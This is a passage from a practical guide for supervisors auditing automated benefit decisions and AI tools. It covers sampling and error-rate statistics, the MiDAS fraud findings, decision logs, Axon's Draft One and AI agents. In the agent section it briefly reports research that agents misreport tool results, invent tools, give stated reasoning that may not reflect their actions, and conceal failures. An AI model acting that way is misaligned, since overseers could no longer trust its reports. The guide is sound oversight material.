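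| "The drinking was years ago." | The dates, though how much old drinking should count is a matter of judgement |
| "The score seems too high." | Nothing, until the reviewer adds a fact |

Reviewers can be wrong about what information the tool uses. In the Douglas County meetings, caseworkers expected high scores for families in which a parent had a criminal record, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found that this distinction was mostly lost in the discussion. Caseworkers also guessed how much weight the tool gave to alcohol or a child's death, which they had no way of knowing. A reason such as "the score is high because of the father's conviction" may sound well informed but be false. The supervisor can check it against the list of inputs and correct the misunderstanding for the whole team.

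Sorting the reasons once a month can reveal problems that no single case would. If five caseworkers report in the same week that the tool missed a family's earlier history, the supervisor should ask technical staff to check the data feed. Allegheny County documents and reviews overrides of its "mandatory" flags, which is a good start. But the fault there mostly removed flags that should have appeared. A screener who investigated one of those families had no flag to override, so a review limited to overrides would have missed those cases.

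Asking for reasons only when staff depart from the score also makes agreement the easier choice. A busy caseworker who can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree may start to agree more. In Allegheny County the extra step was a supervisor's approval, and the 41 mistaken flags may be a sign of that effect. The office could ask for one sentence on every high-stakes decision, or on a random sample of all decisions, whether or not the caseworker followed the score. The supervisor should then read some of the agreements too. If the file for a family with a score of 3 contains a doctor's letter about a broken arm, and the caseworker's note mentions only the score, the supervisor can tell that the case was badly reviewed without knowing whether the forecast will come true.

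## Estimating the error rate from samples and counts

To estimate how many of the month's 2,000 letters are wrong, somebody has to draw a sample, check each letter in it and count the wrong ones. A supervisor with no statistical training can do most of the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Choosing and checking the letters so that the count gives a reliable estimate is harder.

### Drawing and checking the sample

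The supervisor should write down what counts as an error before anyone opens a letter. For the letter office, an error could be a wrong decision, amount or appeal deadline, or a missing fact that would change any of these. A misspelt street name wouldn't count. A letter with three errors counts as one wrong letter, because the aim is to learn how many letters are wrong.

A published error rate is hard to interpret without its definition. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national payment error rate for food benefits at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. That figure adds underpayments to overpayments, so it is not the share of money that went to people who shouldn't have received it.

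The office then draws the letters at random from its own record of what it posted, because a sample drawn from the system's log would miss any letter that wasn't logged. Somebody numbers the letters from 1 to 2,000 and has a spreadsheet pick 100. The first 100 letters of the month, or letters chosen by the vendor or the caseworkers, would be unsuitable because they may differ from the rest.

The supervisor also has to choose whether to sample drafts or posted letters. Drafts show how often the system alone makes errors, while posted letters also reflect the caseworkers' work. Either sample estimates the share of letters that are wrong. This isn't quite the share of claimants affected, because someone who gets three letters in a month has three chances of being selected.

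Where possible, the person who checks the sample should work out the right answer from the file before seeing the letter. This takes longer, and at 15 minutes a file, 100 files take 25 hours. A quicker method is to show the checker the letter with only the decision and the amounts hidden. Some files won't contain enough information to work out the right answer, because a payslip is missing for example, and the office should count those separately. If four of the 100 letters are wrong and another five can't be checked, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 9%.

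American unemployment offices have run audits like this since the 1980s. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that each state draws a random sample of its payments and refusals every week. Trained investigators then reconstruct each decision from information they verify with claimants, employers and others. The sample includes only 360 payments a year in the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in the others. In 2024, investigators gathered enough information to finish 97.8% of the payment cases, so missing evidence had little effect on the result.

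US states sample refusals separately, because an audit of payments alone would miss people who were wrongly refused. *Workers Denied*, a brief from the American workers' rights group NELP, reports that these audits found between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years to be improper.

Reviewers' work may also need checking. FOX 5 NY's *FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits* reports that states review about 50,000 food-benefit cases a year and that a federal department reviews about half of them again.

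### How far out the result could be

Suppose the letter office checks 100 randomly chosen posted letters and finds four wrong. The best estimate is that 4% of letters are wrong, or 80 a month. But another sample of 100 might have contained two wrong letters, or seven. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% range, calculated so that the range would contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such audits. For four in 100, the range is roughly 1.6% to 10%, or about 30 to 200 wrong letters a month.

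NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the American standards agency, gives a formula for the range, known as the Wilson method:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong letters in the sample (0.04), n is the number of letters checked (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. A more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but works badly on small samples. With two wrong letters in 100, it gives an impossible lower limit of −0.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests of AI systems with fewer than a few hundred cases, and recommends the Wilson method or a similar one.

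A supervisor can apply the same formula to other people's figures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published papers on AI benchmarks include any statistics, so a vendor's test report may well give a percentage without a range. The supervisor can work out the range from the number of cases and the number of errors. For example, the Home Office's 45 failures in 203 asylum summaries give a range of 17% to 28%. This assumes the department chose the summaries at random, and no formula can correct for a biased sample or a careless checker.

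Larger samples narrow the range. If the office checks 400 letters and finds 16 wrong, the estimate is still 4%, with a range of about 2.5% to 6.4%. That range is about half as wide as the one from 100 letters, but it takes four times the work.

If the audit finds no errors, the calculation is even simpler. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons the rule that when nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, provided n is over 30. So 100 correct letters are compatible with an error rate of 3%, or 60 wrong letters a month. This is because if 3% of letters were wrong, a random 100 would still all be correct about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). The University of York describes a stricter version that allows only a 2.5% chance and gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

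The same reasoning shows how many letters to check in order to find at least one error. If p is the true error rate, the chance of at least one wrong letter among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Letters needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last figure is larger than the office's monthly output. For errors that rare, random checking is a poor way to find even one.

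### Errors that two reviewers both miss

The calculations so far assume that whoever checks a letter notices when it is wrong. If two people check the same letters separately, the office can estimate how many errors they both missed.

Suppose two experienced caseworkers each read the same 500 letters. One finds 12 wrong letters and the other finds 10, and six letters are on both lists. Together they have found 16. The first caseworker found six of the ten letters on her colleague's list, which suggests that she notices about 60% of errors. If her 12 are 60% of the total, the total is about 20, and four wrong letters have escaped them both. The general formula is

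total errors ≈ a × b / c

where a and b are the numbers that each person found and c is the number they both found. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the version for the errors that both missed, (a − c)(b − c)/c, which is again four. The error rate in the 500 letters is then about 4%, although either caseworker alone would have reported 2.4% or less.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this formula for proofreaders in the 1970s, but Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces it to a 1949 paper and notes that demographers use it to estimate births and deaths. Biologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

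With so few errors, the estimate is unreliable even if the method's assumptions hold. If the caseworkers had shared five letters instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared three, it would be 40. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate becomes dependable as the number of errors grows, but the theorem guarantees nothing for 20 errors and reviewers like these.

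The more serious weakness is that the method also assumes the reviewers' chances of noticing an error are unrelated. Suppose another ten letters misapply the new rule on redundancy pay, and neither caseworker knows that the rule has changed. Their lists would still contain 12 and 10 letters, with six on both, so the formula would still give 20, but the real total would be 30.

The estimate can be too low even when every reviewer has some chance of finding every error, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose there are ten obvious errors that each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and two reviewers find about eight of the same ones. The estimate is then about 15, when there are 30. Much of the overlap comes from the obvious errors, so the reviewers look more thorough than they are.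 Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that conclusions from a related model can be extremely misleading for this reason.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared such estimates with the true number of defects in software requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. One 17-page document contained 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The supervisor should therefore read "about 20" as "probably at least 20". The estimate is still useful because it shows that the two lists, with 16 letters between them, are incomplete.

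An office might prefer to use another AI system as the second reviewer, since it could check all 2,000 letters. But the AI checker also makes errors, and Arawjo argues that nobody should run statistics on its raw verdicts. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the checker's agreement with human reviewers was "almost perfect", even though people usually cite close agreement to defend the practice.

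People can correct the AI checker's estimate by checking a random sample of the same letters and adjusting for the difference between their results and the checker's. Suppose the AI checker marks 5% of the 2,000 letters as wrong. A caseworker then checks a random 100 of the 2,000 against the files and finds nine wrong, while the AI checker had marked six of those 100. The checker understated the error rate by three percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 8%. Calculating the range of uncertainty around that estimate takes software or a statistician. Arawjo's software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human-checked cases.

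### Noticing a change

If a supervisor checks 100 letters a month and finds five wrong in March and ten in April, the difference may be due to chance rather than a decline in the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the office would have to check about 435 letters in each period. With 100 in each, it would detect the rise only about one time in four, so "no significant change since last month" is weak reassurance when it comes from a small audit.

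A chart makes better use of small samples because it compares each month with a longer record. Suppose the office checks 100 letters every month and finds an average of five wrong over the first year. The supervisor draws a line at 5% and an upper limit at

5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 11.5%

so 12 or more wrong letters in a month call for an investigation. That would hardly ever happen by chance. The drawback is that a real doubling of the error rate would also stay below the limit in most months. A lower warning line, at ten wrong letters, detects the change sooner but gives more false alarms:

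| Wrong letters in 100 | Frequency if the true rate is still 5% | Chance in any one month if the rate has risen to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About one month in 35 | 55% |
| 12 or more | About one month in 230 | 30% |

The office could use both limits. At 10 or 11 wrong letters, it would immediately check another 100, and at 12 it would also call the vendor. Even with the upper limit alone, it would have an 88% chance of noticing a doubled error rate within six months.

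The calculation for a lower limit gives −1.5%, the same kind of impossible result that NIST warns about for ranges. A month with no errors is still worth investigating. At a true rate of 5%, it would happen less than 1% of the time, and it may mean that whoever checks the letters has stopped checking them properly. Marking the date of each software update and rule change on the chart also helps. A jump straight after an update is a good reason to rerun the test cases with known answers, although it doesn't prove that the update caused the jump.

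### Checking some letters more heavily

A random sample of 100 letters may contain too few of the kind that worries the supervisor most. If 200 of the month's 2,000 letters go to self-employed claimants, the sample will include about ten. The office can instead check 50 letters to self-employed claimants and 50 to everyone else. Suppose it finds ten wrong in the self-employed group and one in the other.

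It would be a mistake to add these up and report that 11% of letters are wrong, because the audit contained five times as many self-employed claimants as it should have for that purpose. Each group has to count according to its real size:

(200 × 20% + 1,800 × 2%) / 2,000 = 3.8%

The U.S. Department of Labor uses a similar method for refusals. States sample 150 refusals of each of three kinds, regardless of how common each kind is, and then weight the results.

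Heavier checking of some letters is worth it when an error would do more harm, when a type of letter is too rare to turn up by chance, or when a rule has just changed. This leaves the office less certain about the other letters. If one letter in a sample of 50 is wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and in this example that range applies to 1,800 letters. The office should also keep some random checks, because otherwise it will find problems only where it already expects them.

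### Complaints, appeals and Michigan's fraud findings

Complaints take no effort to collect, and they provide evidence that the office doesn't have. If 15 claimants complain in a month and the files show that all 15 are right, then at least 15 letters were wrong, but the total could be much higher. A claimant whose letter awards her £300 too much has no reason to phone, and someone who was refused may not know that the refusal was wrong. A doubling in complaints may only mean that the office has made its phone number more prominent.

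Appeals provide stronger evidence about each case, because a judge hears both sides, but they still cover only the people who appeal. A good example is MiDAS, a system that followed rules written by programmers and that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a court case about the system, explains that failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The penalties could reach four times the original amount. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made many of these findings with no human involvement.

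FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (February 2016) reported the state auditor's figures on appeals. Judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. But they had also sided with the agency in only 21% of its other cases, so the low rate may partly be because people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. New facts also often emerge at a hearing, and a judge may reverse a decision that looked reasonable on the original file. Nobody could tell from the appeals alone how many of the findings that were not appealed were wrong.

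The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in August 2017, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

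Together, these percentages mean that the agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases that never reached a judge. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. A supervisor who assumed that unappealed decisions were right would have been wrong about 70% of the time.

The table can't show whether the investigators halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, and the cases it sent them may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. But the error rate was clearly still very high with human involvement. The agency's interim figures suggest one reason. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a worker's quarterly wages, which can make it look as if someone earned money in weeks when they had no work, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making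 progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who started from the same averages had no independent evidence of what the person earned in a given week.

The definition of an error matters here too. In most of the reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so a finding of overpayment would often have been right. An audit that checked only whether the agency had paid too much would have found a far lower error rate for MiDAS.

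Most accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93%. That figure, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier stage of the review. By then the state had looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review put the rate at 85% for computer-only cases, but the agency's director was still citing 93% in an official letter six years later (Dale, 2023).

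A random sample of 22,427 cases would almost certainly have come within one percentage point of the final figure. The first batch, which was that size, was eight points away, so either its cases differed from the rest or the agency judged the later cases by a different standard. A random sample of a few hundred would have given a better estimate in much less time.

### Outcomes that the office sees for only some cases

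MiDAS findings left files that someone could reopen. Often, though, some cases never produce any evidence to review, because the system's own output determines who gets a closer look.

For example, the vendor's fraud tool flagged 180 of the 200 fraudulent claims in the earlier calculation. If investigators examine only flagged claims, they will find only those 180. The office's records will show that the tool flagged every known fraud, an apparent sensitivity of 100% when the real figure is 90%. If the vendor uses those records to update the tool, the new version will learn only about the kinds of fraud that the old one already caught.

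The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. This is expensive because only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged claims are fraudulent. Investigators who checked 300 of them would find no fraud about half the time. By the rule of three, finding none would mean that up to 1% of unflagged claims, or about 88, could be fraudulent. The office could then rule out hundreds of missed frauds, but it couldn't confirm the vendor's figure of 20.

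Random checks are impossible for some decisions. A court, for example, can't release dangerous defendants just to complete its records. The benefits office can check its back-to-work score more easily. If it has 100 places on a training course and 300 suitable claimants, it could give some of the places by lottery, then compare people with similar scores who did and didn't get the training.

Later outcomes also arrive too late to prevent harm. A six-month outcome reflects the system as it was six months ago, perhaps several updates back. The office should record which version produced each score and wait for the outcomes of everyone scored in a given month before calculating a rate. People who find work quickly tend to appear in the records first, so an early count would make the claimants look more successful than they were.

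### What to give a statistician

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring patterns across many cases as a separate layer of oversight from correcting single outputs. The supervisor can run the audits and keep the chart, but answering some questions about patterns takes statistical training.

A supervisor may want to know whether the system treats some groups worse than others. Ten wrong letters in 50 for the self-employed and one in 50 for everyone else is a wide gap, but a gap of three in 50 against one in 50 could easily be luck. The risk of being misled grows with the number of comparisons. If an office compares 20 pairs of groups that don't differ, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 64% chance of at least one. A gap may also reflect other differences between the groups, such as how complicated their earnings are. A statistician can separate some of these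 effects if the sample is large enough.

A random audit can miss rare, severe harms for years. Suppose one letter in 10,000 wrongly tells a family that the office is stopping all of the family's payments. The office would send one of these about every five months, but a random audit of 100 letters a month would include one only about every eight years. For such harms, the supervisor should have someone search for every letter that says all payments are stopping, and follow up every complaint about one. A statistician can help design the search and estimate what it would miss.

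Slow drift is hard to detect for a similar reason. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% by comparing two periods would take about 8,200 letters from each, which is more than four months of the office's entire output. Some methods add up small changes over many months, but somebody has to choose their settings and allow for changes in the mix of claims.

For each letter in the audit, the office should record the date, the type of claim, the software version, how it chose the letter, and what each reviewer decided, because a statistician can do little with percentages alone. People most often leave out how the letters were chosen. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the 50 letters to self-employed claimants were a random sample or the 50 that had led to complaints.

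## Reading the logs

The system's log should already contain some of the details a statistician needs about each letter, such as its date and software version. A good log can also help a supervisor work out how a wrong letter got through, but it contains only the events that someone decided the system should record.

### One letter, line by line

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator, has published a guide to logs that has no legal force but includes a practical list of contents. Among them are the time of each action, the user's identity, the version and settings of the model, the input and its source, and the output. The letter office also needs the caseworker's edits and final decision. An invented log for one letter, from 9 April, might look like this:

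| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:05 | Input received | File 1182: claim form, February payslip, tenancy agreement |
| 10:43:05 | Draft produced | Refusal; monthly income £1,240; version 4.2 |
| 10:43:10 | Draft opened | Account C07 |
| 10:43:31 | Draft edited | "Ms" changed to "Mrs" |
| 10:43:45 | Draft approved | Account C07; refusal |
| 10:43:58 | Letter sent to printer | Letter 1182-A |

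The first line lists the documents the system received. The supervisor opens the claimant's file and finds a March payslip for £940, which arrived on 3 April and isn't on the list. Either the system never received the payslip or it did and the payslip is missing from the log, and technical staff will have to find out which.

The £1,240 in the second line matches the February payslip, so the system seems to have read its payslip correctly but had one from the wrong month. The supervisor couldn't have learned this from the letter alone.

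The same line gives the version as 4.2, although the office last tested 4.1. A version number may not reflect every change. *Detailed Description of Use Case*, by Axon, an American company that sells technology to police, outlines a plan for the company's report-writing tool to learn each agency's preferred style over time. Two drafts from the same version of such a tool could differ because the tool had learned something in between, so a log should record the settings too.

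The next three lines are about the caseworker. She approved the refusal 35 seconds after opening it, and in that time she corrected the claimant's title but left the income unchanged. The log doesn't show whether she looked at a payslip, because it covers only the letter system. The office's case-file software may keep its own record of who opened which document, which would be independent evidence. "C07" is an account that anyone with the password could have used. The last line shows that the letter went to the printer, but not that it reached the claimant.

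### What a supervisor can check unaided

| Question | How to check | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does every letter have an entry? | Pick posted letters at random and look each one up | Whether the entries are accurate |
| How long did the review take? | Subtract the opening time from the approval time | What the caseworker did in that time |
| Who approved the letter? | Compare the account with the staff rota | Whether somebody else used the account |
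| What changed between the draft and the letter? | Run a word processor's "compare" function | Whether anyone checked the unchanged parts |
| Did the version change without notice? | Find the date each version number first appears and compare it with the vendor's notices | Whether anything changed without a new number |

If 60 randomly chosen letters all have entries, the rule of three implies that up to about 5% of letters could still lack one. An approval from the account of someone on leave means staff are sharing passwords or the log is wrong, and either makes the other names in the log less reliable.

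Edits are most useful when the supervisor looks at a month of them together. Suppose caseworkers often correct names and almost never correct amounts, but the monthly audit keeps finding wrong amounts in posted letters. The supervisor then knows that the caseworkers aren't checking the amounts in the drafts.

The supervisor should also find out whether anyone can retrieve an old log. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but they often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The letter office's supervisor can check this by asking for the log of one letter from five months ago and timing how long it takes to arrive.

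### Forty letters in ten minutes

Suppose the log shows that one caseworker approved 40 letters between 16:40 and 16:50 on a Thursday, or one every 15 seconds. In the experiment with science articles, volunteers with the full text took about 46 seconds for each correct judgement about a single fact. Nobody could have checked the income, dates and legal limit in all 40 letters against the files in those ten minutes.

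But she may have gone through the files during the afternoon and approved the letters together at the end, in which case the log should show that she opened the drafts hours earlier. The 40 letters may also have been identical notices of an annual increase, which need little checking. Or the software may have stored her approvals during a network fault and marked them all with the time it reconnected. The supervisor should ask her and look at which documents she opened in the case-file software.

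The log doesn't show whether any of the letters are wrong. Somebody has to check them against the files to find out. Even if all 40 are right, that doesn't show that the caseworker would have caught an error. If 2% of drafts contain errors, a batch of 40 will contain none about 45% of the time.

If there is no innocent explanation, the office shouldn't tell a claimant or a court that a person reviewed these letters. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says that a process is in effect automated when people accept an output mainly because a system produced it. The EDPS is describing how such work operates in practice, not interpreting the law.

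The workload may be the real problem. At 15 minutes a file, checking 40 files takes ten hours, so a caseworker with a target of 40 letters a day can't check every file properly and still meet the target.

Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones. A draft can stay open for 20 minutes while the caseworker is at lunch. And if staff learn that the supervisor questions any review shorter than a minute, they can leave each draft open for a minute.

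### Draft One and the missing first drafts

A supervisor can compare a draft with the final text only if someone has kept the draft. Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras, originally kept no drafts. An officer edits the text and signs a statement that they have reviewed it. If the police department uses another company's records system, the officer then pastes the report into that system.

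In July 2025, EFF, an American digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation into the records left by a tool that drafts them. The log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which the tool might turn into an agreement or a confession. If the final report contained a false admission, nobody could tell from the records whether the software or the officer had put it there. A police chief also could not count how often officers corrected the tool.

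Axon had designed it this way. One of its product managers said in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee pointed out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. In a statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon argued that the tool matches long-standing practice, in which police save only the final, approved report.

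EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. For supervision, EFF has the better argument, because the first AI draft is the most direct evidence of how well Draft One works, whereas an officer's early drafts are not evidence of how well a word processor works. Keeping drafts does have drawbacks, because they contain personal details and somebody has to store them securely and eventually delete them.

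California Penal Code section 13663, which became law in October 2025, requires police agencies to keep the first draft of a report created with AI for as long as they keep the official report. For the same period, they must keep an audit trail that identifies who used AI to create the report and any footage that went into it. The official report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signature verifying the facts. The law defines the first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced and doesn't require agencies to save later edits.

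When the governor signed the law, EFF noted that police using Draft One would have major problems complying. Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it. Axon then announced an option to keep original drafts, scheduled for release in December 2025. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off by default, is available only in the US, and saves only the unedited original.

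A supervisor in a California police department has two settings to check. One saves drafts. The other deletes each draft when the department deletes the related footage, which may be before it deletes the report. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than footage not to use the second setting.

Even with the first draft, a supervisor can't always tell who supplied a particular fact. Officers can type or dictate extra details before the tool writes anything. Axon's log shows that they added details, but the system doesn't keep the words. If a draft describes a man making "a threatening gesture", another of EFF's examples, and nobody mentions a gesture on the recording, the officer may have added it or the tool may have invented it.

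Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft before they submit it. This is a weak check because the software counts moved words as changed, so an officer could meet the target by reordering the paragraphs.

The log is better at revealing when an officer misclassifies an incident to get a draft. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. The log records the incident type and charge level for every request, including blocked ones. If an officer requests a draft about a felony and a minute later requests one about a misdemeanour from the same footage, the supervisor can see both requests. The officer may have been correcting a mistake, so the next step is to check the charge in the final report.

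In 2025 some departments couldn't find their AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 by searching for the words "draft one", which appeared in a disclosure on each report. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, which should make AI-written reports easier to find. The letter office can easily avoid this problem by putting a fixed phrase or code in every letter the system drafts.

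### What European law requires

The EU requires logs for high-risk AI systems but mostly doesn't specify what they must contain. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

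The article does not expressly require a letter system to keep first drafts or edits. An office that wants them kept should include that requirement in its contract with the vendor.

Articles 19 and 26, which AESIA reproduces, require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If the letter office were in the EU and its system counted as high-risk, it might have very few logs to keep, because the vendor runs the system on its own computers. Six months may also be too short for reviewing past decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017, nearly four years after making the earliest ones.

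These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 12 applies from 2 August 2028.

### What needs technical staff

A supervisor can't tell from reading a log whether somebody has deleted or altered entries. Consecutive entry numbers help a little, because a jump from 5,011 to 5,013 shows that an entry is missing. But a person who deletes an entry may be able to renumber the rest.

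A stronger method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The vendor could still recalculate the whole series, so technical staff should copy the latest fingerprint each night to a place the vendor can't reach. If they recalculate the series from the log a month later and it still matches a copied fingerprint, the entries up to that point are almost certainly unchanged. The method can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it or detect events the system never recorded.

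Finding the cause of an error usually takes an experiment. The log for file 1182 suggests the system gave the wrong income because it didn't have the March payslip. Technical staff can run the same version several times with the original three documents, and several more times with the payslip added. If the draft gives £1,240 every time without the payslip and £940 every time with it, the explanation is very likely right. The staff would still have to find out why the payslip never reached the system.

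Technical staff can test whether the log is complete. They list every action the system can take, such as printing a letter, sending an email or changing a claimant's record, then trigger each one with an invented case and check the log for an entry. The supervisor can understand a result such as "emails leave no entry" without technical training, and can ask for a new test after each update.

### Records of AI agents

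Logs are much harder to read when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. Suppose the vendor offers the office an agent that handles changes in claimants' earnings. It reads the claimant's message, searches the file, recalculates the award, changes the payment and writes to the claimant. The log for one case might contain 140 steps. At 20 seconds a step, a supervisor would need about 47 minutes to read it, which may be longer than doing the job by hand.

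*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that some of it sits in components that can change or disappear. The EU AI Act's logging rules may not help, because agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

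An agent's record also mixes two kinds of entry. Some come from ordinary software, such as the payment system's confirmation that it received a request for £940. Others are text the model wrote about its own work, such as "The employer has confirmed the new wage, so I will update the award." Only the confirmation can be independent evidence. The supervisor should still get it directly from the payment system, because agents sometimes misreport what other software returned to them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this problem and on agents that invented tools that didn't exist.

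Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, and they don't say how often either problem occurs. The evidence is reason enough not to treat the stated reasoning as proof, but an office can't use it to estimate how often its own agent's account will be false.

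The stated reasoning is still worth searching. If the model wrote "his surname suggests he may have income abroad", the supervisor has a strong reason to investigate, even though something else may have driven the decision. A respectable reason proves much less. The supervisor can also check factual statements. If the model wrote that the employer confirmed the wage, there should be an earlier message from the employer, and the claim has no support without one.

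People with technical training also struggle to oversee agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became so distant from the code that they found it hard to fix simple problems. A manager without technical training is unlikely to follow an agent's steps any better, though a former caseworker might notice a misapplied benefit rule that a developer would miss. The research was about programming, so it is only indirect evidence for a benefits office.

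A supervisor can more realistically read only the steps that changed something outside the agent, such as payments, messages and deletions. There might be six of these among the 140. Technical staff would have to build a filter to find these steps and test whether it misses any. The office could also require a person's approval before each of these steps, although people who approve many requests tend to stop checking them carefully.

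### Checking the result outside the agent

For many tasks, the supervisor can learn more by checking the result than by reading the log. If the agent reports that it paid a claimant £940, the office's bank statement will show whether the money left the account.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude seemed to do well at first, finding suppliers for drinks that employees wanted and adjusting the stock to their tastes. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, partly because Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes for less than they cost. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A manager could have discovered these losses from the accounts and the stockroom without reading Claude's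 reasoning, but only after they had happened.

Checking the bank statement is enough if the supervisor only needs to know whether the payment happened, the agent can't alter the bank's records, and the office can reverse a mistake. To check that £940 was the right amount, the supervisor still needs the payslip and the rule. The statement also leaves out everything else the agent did, which could include silently editing or deleting files or making private data public, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

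The office should check that each approved payment appears in the bank's records, to find payments that never went out. It should also check that each payment in the bank's records has an approval, to find money that nobody authorised, such as a second payment to the same person. Comparing only the monthly totals could miss both errors, because a missing payment of £940 and an extra payment of £940 cancel out.

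The more systems an agent can reach, the more outside records the supervisor has to check. If it can only request payments and send letters, there are two. If it can also read email, change addresses and delete documents, there are at least five, and some of those systems may not keep records that the supervisor can understand. Before the office starts using the agent, the supervisor should ask technical staff to remove any access that the job doesn't need.

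## Handling failure reports

Suppose Mr Reid phones the benefits office on 12 May. His letter puts his income at £1,880 a month and refuses him help with his rent, and he complains that the office has counted his wages twice. He may be right, or he may have misread the letter or forgotten to mention a second job. The supervisor has to find out which, and whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. The procedure has seven steps:

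1. Record the report in the person's own words.
2. Save the evidence before anyone changes it.
3. Confirm what happened from a source the system did not write.
4. Look for similar cases.
5. Decide whether to pause some or all of the system's work.
6. Send technical staff a specific question.
7. Check the repair on the original case and on new ones.

### One complaint about wages

Whoever takes the call should write down the date and the caller's exact words, such as "they've counted my wages twice". If the note reads "claimant disputes income", a later search for double counting won't find it.

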